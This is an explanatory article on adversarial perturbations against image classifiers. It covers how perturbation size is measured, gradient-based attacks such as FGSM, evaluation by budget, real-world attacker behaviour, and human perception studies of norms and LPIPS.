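# Adversarial perturbation size, detectability, and the cost of least-likely-class attacks

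## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is its size measured?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, chosen to make the model err. The input is usually a photograph and the model an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "panda" or "gibbon". The altered picture is called an adversarial example. It still shows the same thing, but the model now assigns it to the wrong class. Attacks on spam filters came earlier, but for deep networks the term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that changes a person could hardly see could switch a network's answer. Most papers on the subject report the size of the change, but they measure it in different ways, and a change that is small by one measure can be large by another.

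### Images, classifiers and attacks

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of an often attacked network, Inception v3, has 268,203 values. An ordinary 8-bit file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many papers divide by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1.

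The network turns this list, $x$, into one raw score per class, the logit $z_i$. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The cross-entropy loss $J(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$ measures how badly the network does on an image $x$ whose true class is $y$. In this example, the loss is 0.14 if the first class is the true one and 4.14 if the third is. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels.

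The altered image is $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The source class is the image's true class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong class, called the target class. The target may be the least-likely class, which is the one with the lowest probability on the unaltered image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) observe that an untargeted attack is a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. The smallest perturbation that reaches a given target class is therefore at least as large as the smallest one that reaches any wrong class, but the size of the difference has to be measured experimentally.

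The geometry behind this is simple for a linear classifier, one whose logits are weighted sums of the pixel values. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. If the source class $s$ and another class $t$ have weight vectors $w_s$ and $w_t$, the distance from the image to the surface where those two classes tie is

$$\frac{z_s - z_t}{\lVert w_s - w_t \rVert}$$

An attacker who wants class $t$ must move the image at least this far, and further if a third class still scores higher there. The distance depends on both the gap between the logits and how fast that gap closes as the pixels change, so a class with a very low logit is not necessarily far away. Real networks are not linear. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explains the DeepFool attack, which treats the network as linear around the current image, steps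 to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats until the class changes.

### Norms and mean squared error

Three measures of $\delta$ dominate the literature, all from the family of $L_p$ norms. For an image with $n$ values they are

$$L_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i^2}, \qquad L_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L0 is the number of values changed (Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so that a change to any of a pixel's three colours counts once). L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, however many others change too. Engineers also use the mean squared error, which is L2 squared and divided by the number of values:

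$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2 = \frac{L_2^2}{n}$$

Changing every value of the 299 by 299 colour image by 16 out of 255 moves each value by 16/255 on the 0 to 1 scale, so L∞ is 0.063. The mean squared error is 0.063 squared, or about 0.0039. L2 is 0.063 times the square root of 268,203, or about 32.5, which is the largest L2 that an L∞ of 16/255 permits at this resolution. In practice, the actual L2 is slightly lower because some pixels are too close to pure black or white to change by the full amount.

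A very different perturbation can also have an L2 of 32.5. Switching a value from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum of squares, so an attacker could reach the same L2 by switching 1,056 values. At three values per pixel, that turns 352 pixels from black to white, roughly a 19 by 19 square.

| Measure (0 to 1 scale) | Every value moved by 16/255 | 352 pixels turned from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| L0, in values | 268,203 | 1,056 |
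| L2 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| L∞ | 0.063 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |

A perturbation can be spread thinly over the whole photograph, where it looks like faint grain, or concentrated in a small area, such as a white block on a dark ground covering 0.4% of the picture. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) contrasts attacks of each kind. Its own method may change every pixel, but only slightly, while an attack on face recognition by Sharif and colleagues made large changes to only the pixels on a pair of glasses frames.

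Perturbations of equal length can affect an image's content differently. In a set of lecture slides, Goodfellow (2016) showed three perturbations, each with an L2 norm of 3.96. One changed the image into a real example of another class, a random one left the class unchanged, and the third produced what he called a "rubbish class" input, which no longer belonged to any class. A small L2 norm therefore does not guarantee that the true content survives, as the definition of an adversarial example requires.

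Comparing figures across papers takes care because researchers use different scales and averages. Szegedy and colleagues reported the root-mean-square change, which is the square root of the mean squared error. For one small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 values per image, they needed an average of 0.058, or an L2 of about 1.6. The same 0.058 on a 299 by 299 colour photograph would be an L2 of 30, even though the average change per value is the same.

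These norms may not match what people see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes them as a proxy for human perception and calls the assumption behind them not well founded. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which is nearly invisible but large in norm.

### The fast gradient sign method and its iterated form

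The best-known recipe for a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker fixes a budget ε, the largest L∞ allowed, and asks which perturbation within it raises the loss most. The network's gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that value increases. If the loss were linear in the pixels, each value would contribute independently, and the best choice for each would be to move the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Hence the rule

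$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The attack takes one backward pass through the network. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the rule is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to distinguish MNIST 3s and 7s, and an attack with ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They justified so large an ε on the grounds that each MNIST pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits without difficulty.

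Their explanation for why tiny changes suffice is also arithmetical. If a linear score has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, changing every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, while the perturbation's L∞ size stays at $\epsilon$. If the signs were picked at random instead, the changes would mostly cancel out. With weights of equal magnitude, the score would typically shift by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, some 518 times less in an image of 268,203 values. The experiments of Szegedy and colleagues fit this explanation. The MNIST network that failed on every image at an adversarial distortion of 0.058 made no errors under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and erred on only 5% of images at 0.3. A perturbation's size alone is therefore a poor measure of its harm to the classifier,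 which depends mostly on its direction.

A real network's gradient changes as the image moves, and one large step can therefore overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues replaced it with many small ones in what they called the basic iterative method:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big\}$$

At each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient, moves every value by α, and then clips the result so that every value stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on that scale and used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε as the number of steps, which gives 20 steps when ε is 16. Both rules as written are untargeted. To target a chosen class, including the least likely one, the attacker lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the true class.

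### Fixed budget or minimum perturbation

Researchers report how well an attack did in two ways. The first is to fix a budget ε and count how often the attack succeeds within it. Most published comparisons do this. For example, RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses a standard bundle of attacks called AutoAttack at a single budget, such as an L∞ of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The second way is to look for the minimum perturbation on each image, which is the smallest change that achieves the attacker's aim. Szegedy and colleagues began by seeking the smallest L2 change that would make the network output a chosen label. Because the exact problem is hard, they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for that label, searching over the weight.

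The two are linked. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the share of images that a model still classifies correctly at budget ε as

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x_k) > \epsilon\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $d(x_k)$ is the size of the smallest successful perturbation found on the $k$-th one. Plotted against ε, this gives a falling curve. A fixed-budget result is one point on it, and the median minimum perturbation is the budget at which accuracy has dropped to a half. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) makes the practical case for the second method: once the minimum sizes are known, accuracy at every budget follows without running the attack again.

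A single number taken from the curve can mislead, because the curves for two attacks can cross. For example, attack A might need perturbations of size 2, 2, 2 and 20 on four images, while attack B needs 5 on each. At a budget of 4, A succeeds on three images and B on none. At a budget of 8, B succeeds on all four and A still on three. A therefore looks stronger by median perturbation size (2 against 5) but weaker by mean (6.5 against 5).

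The ranking of attacks can change with the perturbation budget. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, at budgets from 2 to 128 out of 255. The basic iterative method did better than the fast method below 48 but then stopped improving. The fast method kept improving until accuracy was almost zero at 128, where people could no longer recognise the images either. The ranking of defences can also change. On CIFAR-10, Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 defences they tested moved by at least five positions in an L2 ranking when the budget exceeded the standard one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already argued for reporting the whole curve of accuracy against budget rather than the median distance or the accuracy at one budget.

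The success rate of an attack with no budget, meaning no limit on perturbation size, is uninformative. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that such an attack should always succeed eventually, if only by turning the image into a real instance of the other class, so the useful measure is the mean or median distance it needed. That distance is an upper bound on the minimum, since a better search might find a smaller change. Wiyatno and colleagues cite results in which DeepFool's perturbations were five times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ten times smaller on ImageNet. The fast gradient sign method is not designed to find the minimum. It uses its whole budget for every image and target, so the L∞ norm of its perturbation is just the ε the researcher chose. Comparing the perturbation sizes that different targets require means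 measuring minimum perturbations, or success rates over a range of budgets.

A common argument uses these measurements to draw a conclusion about what a classifier has learned, in four steps. First, larger perturbations are easier for people to notice, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) states of the fast gradient sign method. Second, they are easier for automated detectors to catch; *Adversarial Training* (2019) calls attacks with bigger budgets easier to detect "by a program or by humans". Third, forcing a chosen wrong answer, especially the least likely one, takes a larger perturbation than forcing just any wrong answer. Fourth, the extra size needed shows how far apart in meaning the classifier has placed the original and target classes.

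## Why do attackers keep perturbations small?

The first two steps of that argument matter to an attacker only if a person or a program is checking for altered images. Papers often conflate four reasons for keeping a perturbation small. A person may inspect the image, software may screen it, and the image must keep enough of its content to serve the attacker's purpose. The fourth reason is a convenience of measurement that matters to researchers but not to attackers, because a researcher who scores attacks needs a rule that guarantees the true label has not changed.

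### The researcher's rule

To count an attack as a success, a researcher must know that the altered picture still belongs to its source class. Having people check every picture would be slow, so researchers limit the norm of the perturbation instead. If no change within ε could turn a panda into anything else, a program can label every image within ε of a panda photograph as a panda and score the classifier's answers automatically. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this "label propagation". They add that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm-limited attack as an easily evaluated toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones.

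An attacker can judge whether a change is noticeable by looking at the picture. A limit on perturbation size also excludes many changes that an attacker could use. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving an image sideways by one pixel. Suppose a 299 by 299 photograph contains one sharp edge between black and white, running from top to bottom. The shift turns 299 pixels from black to white (or the reverse), which changes 897 values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, L∞ is 1 and L2 is about 30. That is nearly the L2 of changing every value in the photograph by 16/255, but hardly anyone would notice the shift.

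### Who looks at the image, and for how long?

Whether people notice a change depends on whether they have the original beside it, how long they look and whether they have any reason to search for differences. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

| Rule for the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
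| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input | A disguise at a guarded entrance |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Software screens uploaded photos and videos, often before any person sees them, and the people who see them later have no original to compare them with. Viewers of the pirated boxing match want the upload to get through, and they tolerate odd cropping or a re-filmed television screen for the whole fight as long as they can still follow it. Only the copyright-matching software can compare the upload with the original, and the pirate has to change the video enough that the software fails to match the two, which encourages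 larger changes.

A guard at a face-recognition gate might see each visitor for a few seconds. The guard has never seen the visitor's undisguised face, so it doesn't matter how much the disguise changes it, as long as the result looks like an ordinary face. Gilmer and colleagues think that an attacker who must pass for a particular person would prefer a good prosthetic mask, which also fools the guard, to patterned glasses that fool only the camera. If there is no guard, the attacker can wear anything that fools the camera. Raff, Benaroch and Farris make a related point in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They note that when someone wears a printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition, anyone watching can see that the wearer is hiding. The patch draws attention because it looks odd, and no norm measures how odd something looks.

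A driver sees a road sign for only seconds and has no picture of it from before the tampering to compare it with. People know what a stop sign looks like, but they are used to seeing stickers and scratches on one. A subtle change could still help the attacker, since a sign that nobody reports stays in place longer.

A medical scan comes closest to the laboratory rule. The attacker must work with one patient's image, and a radiologist may study it for minutes, perhaps alongside the patient's earlier scans but without an untampered copy of the same file. Raff and colleagues object that an intruder who can reach the scan undetected would find it much easier to alter the patient's record.

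A small perturbation also leaves the image's content intact, so a person who reads the image can see the right answer and overrule the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues describe a driver who alters a licence plate to fool traffic cameras. Making the software misread the plate only leads to a human review, whereas a spray that overexposes the photograph stops the reviewer from reading it too. Similarly, if a cheque is altered so that a bank's software reads a larger amount, a teller who looks at it will see the real amount. An imperceptible perturbation is therefore useful mainly when somebody sees the image but leaves the decision to the machine.

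Software that detects tampering rarely has the original and works from statistical traces, which depend on more than the perturbation's size. Detection also depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker settles on a method first, the defender can collect samples and train a detector on them. But an attacker who knows the detector can design the perturbation to evade it, which is how Carlini and Wagner defeated many published detectors, as a later section describes.

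### Do attackers need invisibility at all?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and could not find a convincing one. Subtlety was sometimes an advantage, for instance because it made the attack easier to deny, but an attacker who failed with a subtle change could always try a cruder one or start from another picture. Yet well over fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker receives a random image and may only make changes with a small norm. The usual motivating example was an altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car crash. They responded with a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Knocking a sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning, works on every model and from every angle, and already happens, so designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

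They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the classifier to make an ordinary mistake. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this attack because it made some errors on unaltered test images, and many had made those errors more common.

A defence that works within a norm limit may give little protection outside it. In an experiment on MNIST digits, researchers attacked a network defended by Madry and colleagues, which others had failed to break within its L∞ limit of 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two steps from the ink. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well. This attack needed no access to the network's weights, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

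How often attackers use small perturbations also decides whether a defence against them is worth having, because such defences usually cost accuracy. Raff and colleagues put this in a simple model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that the robust version gives up. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, that the robust one errs no more on attacks than on anything else, and that all errors cost the same. The two then do equally well when

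$$z = pA$$

If the standard classifier is 95% accurate and one input in a hundred is an attack, the robust classifier must be at least 94.05% accurate. If attackers knock over signs instead of perturbing inputs, $p$ is close to zero and almost any loss of accuracy is too much. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is a strong assumption (a bank would lose far more to a fraudster than to an honest mistake), and dropping it can reverse the result.

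The main reply is that small perturbations are useful to study even if nobody uses them. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, added a note to it defending small-norm research as basic science that may later bear on security. He also disagreed with his co-authors about ordinary errors. He argued that it matters for security whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that the fast gradient sign method immediately finds such errors in most undefended networks. Raff and colleagues are sceptical about the threat, but they also defend the research because it can help researchers understand what models learn and why.

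Another reason to keep perturbations small is that a classifier that fails under tiny changes is also open to anyone allowed larger ones, since an attacker with more freedom can always imitate one with less. But a classifier that withstands tiny changes may still fail under larger ones, as the background attack on MNIST showed. This limits the hope that solutions to the toy problem will carry over to broader attacks, and Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best solutions mostly optimised the norm-based score directly and seemed not to generalise. Seven years later, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) judged that most defences from a decade of work had turned out to be flawed and had added little measurable progress, though they blame poor evaluation and badly chosen objectives more than the small-perturbation rule itself.

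The reply is good enough for the four-step argument when the question is what a classifier has learned, because distances to a decision boundary can be informative whether or not a criminal ever crosses one. It helps less with the steps about noticing the perturbation, which assume there is an observer, because many real settings don't have one.

### What attackers do outside the laboratory

The best field evidence on images comes from *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019), which studied pornographic pictures that underground advertisers post on social media to promote illicit goods and services. The advertisers add a web link or contact number to the pictures and alter them to get past the platforms' filters for explicit content. The researchers identified over 4,000 such pictures among about 4.04 million images from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two large Chinese platforms.

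These attackers made large changes that people could plainly see. They added noise and texture, blurred or covered parts of the picture, and sometimes turned it grey, which defeats detectors that look for skin colour. One picture showed different content on a white background than on a black one. The advertisers limited the distortion because a picture with no sexual appeal left would not sell anything to its audience. In slides on the work, Yuan and colleagues distinguish these images from both adversarial examples with faint noise and pictures too corrupted to mean anything.

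Of the pictures altered by these crude methods, 35.6% got past all four detectors tested, including Google's and Baidu's. That figure somewhat overstates the attackers' success, because Yuan and colleagues counted only pictures that had already evaded at least one of the four. Their search tool also used a neural network to recognise explicit regions, so it would have missed pictures with faint perturbations that happened to fool that network too.

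Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), several of whom work in the security industry, reached a similar view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system that flags websites posing as a trusted brand to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found simple tricks that had been around for decades.

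This is weaker evidence of absence than it looks, because a page with a well-made perturbation could have made the detector confidently wrong, so it would not have been among the uncertain ones. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they "cannot prove" yet whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detectors, repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but adds no field data.

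The economics they describe make the absence plausible. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, many of them not based on deep learning, and the early ones block attackers who send large numbers of trial inputs. An attacker may get no usable feedback from such a system. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector in as few queries as possible, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

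In a larger study of phishing, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven detectors on about 451,000 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Many of the evasions they describe are plainly visible. Attackers removed the brand's logo or the login form, changed the logo's colours, or wrote "facebook" in capitals in another typeface. The researchers also tested computed perturbations, but they made those themselves.

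Phishing is also where a motive for subtlety is easiest to find, because victims remember the genuine login page and may be put off by one that looks wrong. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, a page in the vendor's catalogue of phishing techniques, describes attackers who shift a page's colours too slightly for a person to notice but enough to disrupt an automated comparison with the real page. The vendor does not report the number of such cases or the size of the colour changes, but it describes real attackers keeping a change small so that people will not notice it, as the research literature usually assumes.

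Some frauds against image classifiers involve no perturbation. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The costliest was a fraud on a Chinese government tax system, in which thieves animated stolen photographs into fake video of the victims, passed the face check and took $77 million.

### What a small perturbation costs the attacker

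A minimum perturbation leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where the target class scores only slightly higher than the others. Anything that disturbs the image can push it back. Websites resize and recompress uploads, and photographing the image adds noise and changes the angle and lighting. Even saving the file can be enough, because the software rounds each pixel value to a whole number, which erases any change of less than half a level.

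The linear classifier of the previous section shows how much extra size safety requires. Suppose the attacker wants the target class $t$ to lead the source class $s$ by a margin $m$ in logits, and expects processing to remove a fraction $r$ of the perturbation's effect. The smallest sufficient L2 size is then

$$\frac{(z_s - z_t) + m}{(1-r)\,\lVert w_s - w_t \rVert}$$

If two logits differ by 4 and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2, the minimum perturbation has size 2. An attacker who wants a logit lead of 2 and expects to lose a quarter of the perturbation's effect needs one of size 4.

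Subtle perturbations are especially hard to use on road signs. In slides from 2024, the security practitioner Mathis Hammel lists two conditions for them to work: the model must receive the altered image bit for bit, and the attacker must have full access to the model. Neither is realistic for a car on a road. To overcome noise, he suggests larger stickers. Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial images to test how much of the perturbation survives a camera, an experiment discussed below with their least-likely-class attack.

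An attacker without access to the model must build the perturbation on a substitute and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. A larger perturbation can make up for some of this uncertainty, but it risks being easier to see. Defenders can take advantage of small perturbations with little effort. Ji and colleagues recommend rescaling and denoising images before they reach the detector, though this would do little against a phisher who simply deletes the logo.

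## Does perturbation size predict what people notice?

The four-step argument starts from the claim that people notice larger perturbations more easily. This is obviously true in a loose sense, because an unchanged picture has nothing to notice and a large enough change hides the picture altogether. But to set a budget, a researcher would need a measure of size with a threshold that separates every change people miss from every change they notice.

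Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, stated this stricter claim as a hypothesis and tested it. They allowed for any norm of the form

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

which gives L2 when $p$ is 2 and approaches L∞ as $p$ grows. According to the hypothesis, there is one exponent $p^*$ for all images and, for each image $x_0$, one threshold $r(x_0)$. A typical observer who compares an altered version $x$ with the original then

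$$\text{sees no difference if } \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_{p^*} < r(x_0), \qquad \text{notices one if } \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_{p^*} \geq r(x_0)$$

The threshold may vary between photographs, but for any one photograph it has to hold for every kind of change, including faint grain, a white block and the pattern that an attack computes. Psychologists call such a threshold the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate.

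Researchers have asked people three different questions: whether a difference is visible beside the original, whether an image looks altered on its own, and whether they can still name the object in it. Only one of these questions tests this hypothesis, and the answers can differ for the same picture. If an attacker turns a green wall blue, the change is obvious beside the original, but the blue wall may look normal on its own. A handwritten 7 covered in grey speckle looks altered, but people still read it as a 7.

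### Changes seen beside the original

To find the thresholds, Sen and colleagues let people increase the perturbation themselves. Each participant saw a photograph $x_0$, and each press of an arrow key added one unit of a fixed pattern $v$, so the image after $a$ presses was $x_0 + av$. Participants could step back with the other arrow key, as far as the original photograph. They submitted the image as soon as it looked different to them.

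The photographs showed a panda, a macaw and a cat, all familiar from earlier papers, at 299 by 299 pixels. Each had ten perturbation patterns. Two came from attacking Inception v3, one with the fast gradient sign method and one with projected gradient descent, a close relative of the basic iterative method. The other eight changed a chosen set of values by equal amounts, raising dark values and lowering light ones. The set could be a single red value, 288 values (scattered, in a small block or around the animal's eyes), a central block of 101 by 101 pixels, or all 268,203 values.

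Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Four of the 34 trials were checks in which the picture suddenly turned noisy at the twentieth step. The analysis covers only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of that point in all four checks.

The patterns with equal changes make the hypothesis easy to test, because their norm has a simple form. If $s$ values each move by $a$, then

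$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = a\, s^{1/p}$$

Two patterns that changed the same number of values became noticeable at different $a$, although perturbation size predicts the same $a$ for both, whatever $p$ is. In the cat photograph, the median participant noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at $a = 62$, but noticed changes to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at $a = 37$. On the panda, people noticed scattered changes at 57.5 if the 288 values were the reds of 288 pixels, but at 31 if they were all three colours of 96 pixels.

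The formula also gives the value $p$ would need if the hypothesis were true. On the cat, people noticed an 8 by 12 pixel block (288 values) at a median of 35 and the 101 by 101 block (30,603 values) at 12. These two have the same norm only if $p$ is $\ln(30{,}603/288) / \ln(35/12)$, or about 4.4. On the panda, however, the threshold rose from 6 to 9.5 when the pattern grew from the large block to the whole picture, and no value of $p$ can produce a rise. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the block stood out against the black and white fur.

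The usual norms predict very poorly what people notice. On the macaw image, people noticed the projected gradient descent pattern at a median L2 of 1,049 (with pixel values from 0 to 255) but the whole-image pattern only at 4,402. These are root-mean-square changes of about 2 and 8.5 levels, respectively. The whole-image pattern roughly amounts to lowering the contrast, which people seem to tolerate much better than the irregular texture an attack adds.

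Sen and colleagues also tried three measures that do not compare images pixel by pixel. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. Earth mover's distance measures how much of one image's histogram of pixel values must be moved, and how far, to match the other's. The third measure is the distance between the two images in the final hidden layer of Inception v3. None of them gave a constant threshold either. On the macaw, the median just noticeable image was 1.8 from the original by the Inception measure for scattered red dots and 13.6 for projected gradient descent. This gap is unsurprising because the attack was designed to change that network's output.

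A later version of the work, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), gives each measure a single score, calculated by dividing the largest median threshold among the ten patterns by the smallest. A measure that matched human perception would score 1.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
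| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| Inception v3 features (Euclidean) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

These ratios overstate the problem for an ordinary attack, because much of the spread comes from patterns that change a single value. Participants could add at most 128 to that value, so the pattern's L2 cannot exceed 128, and the whole-image threshold of 4,402 on the macaw is at least 34 times as large. About half of the participants gave up on these patterns without seeing anything, and the table leaves out their answers. Without the single-value patterns, the L2 ratios would be much smaller, but the fourfold gap on the macaw would remain.

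L3 scores best on the macaw and the cat, and L∞ scores best on the panda. L3 cubes each change before adding them up, so it gives large changes more weight than L2 does but still reflects how many values changed.

A defender who relies on the common L∞ budget of 8 out of 255 can overlook attacks that people would not notice. The small block on the cat photograph made Inception v3 classify the image as "lynx" from $a = 20$ onwards, but the median participant did not notice it until $a = 35$. The budget excludes every image between those values. It also allows some perturbations that people do notice, such as the fast gradient sign pattern on the panda, which they noticed at an L∞ of 4, half the limit.

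Few researchers had checked whether perturbation size predicts what people notice. Of 32 papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 measured attacks with a pixel norm, and each of those had over a hundred citations. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception well, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

Three photographs are a small sample, and the procedure made changes unusually easy to find because participants knew that a change was coming and could switch back to the original at any time. Their thresholds are probably near the lower limit of what people can see, well below what a casual viewer would notice.

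### Measures built to match people

The failure of pixel norms has led researchers to measures that compare images through a neural network. The most widely used is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It runs both images through a network trained to classify pictures and compares the activations inside. At each position in each layer, the activations are a vector with one entry per channel, and LPIPS rescales that vector to length 1. It then divides each layer by the square root of its width times its height, so that large layers do not dominate, and joins all the layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is

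$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2$$

Zhang and colleagues also fitted weights to human judgements, but *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) used the version without them. The study tested whether this version tracks what people notice across very different attacks. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. The blank screen removes the flicker that gives a change away when one image directly replaces another. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs "different", which is the rate to expect for a change that people can't see.

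Laidlaw and colleagues tested seven attacks at three size limits each, with each limit double the one before. Five were an L∞ attack, an L2 attack, one that alters the image's JPEG coefficients, one that shifts pixels sideways (StAdv) and one that recolours the image (ReColorAdv). They devised the other two, PPGD and LPA, and limited them by LPIPS instead of a pixel norm.

| Attack and limits | Small | Medium | Large |
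|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4, 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (600, 1,200, 2,400 on the 0 to 255 scale) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG coefficients (0.0625, 0.125, 0.25) | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Shifted pixels, StAdv (0.025, 0.05, 0.1) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring, ReColorAdv (0.03, 0.06, 0.12) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

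The percentages are the shares of altered pairs that people called different, and they rise with perturbation size for all seven attacks. At the common budget of 8/255, people called about two in five altered pairs different.

LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different, far better than L2. Even LPIPS from a network with random weights did better than L2. But Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the 0.94 correlation from averages, comparing the mean LPIPS of each attack's images with the share of those images that people noticed were altered. Averaging removes the differences between individual pictures, so the correlation is weak evidence that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice changes to a particular photograph.

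In the last two rows of the table, PPGD and LPA had the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, yet people noticed 9% of PPGD's images and 27% of LPA's. PPGD may have used less of its limit, which may explain part of the difference. But if both attacks used the full limit, equal LPIPS distances led to very different rates of noticing.

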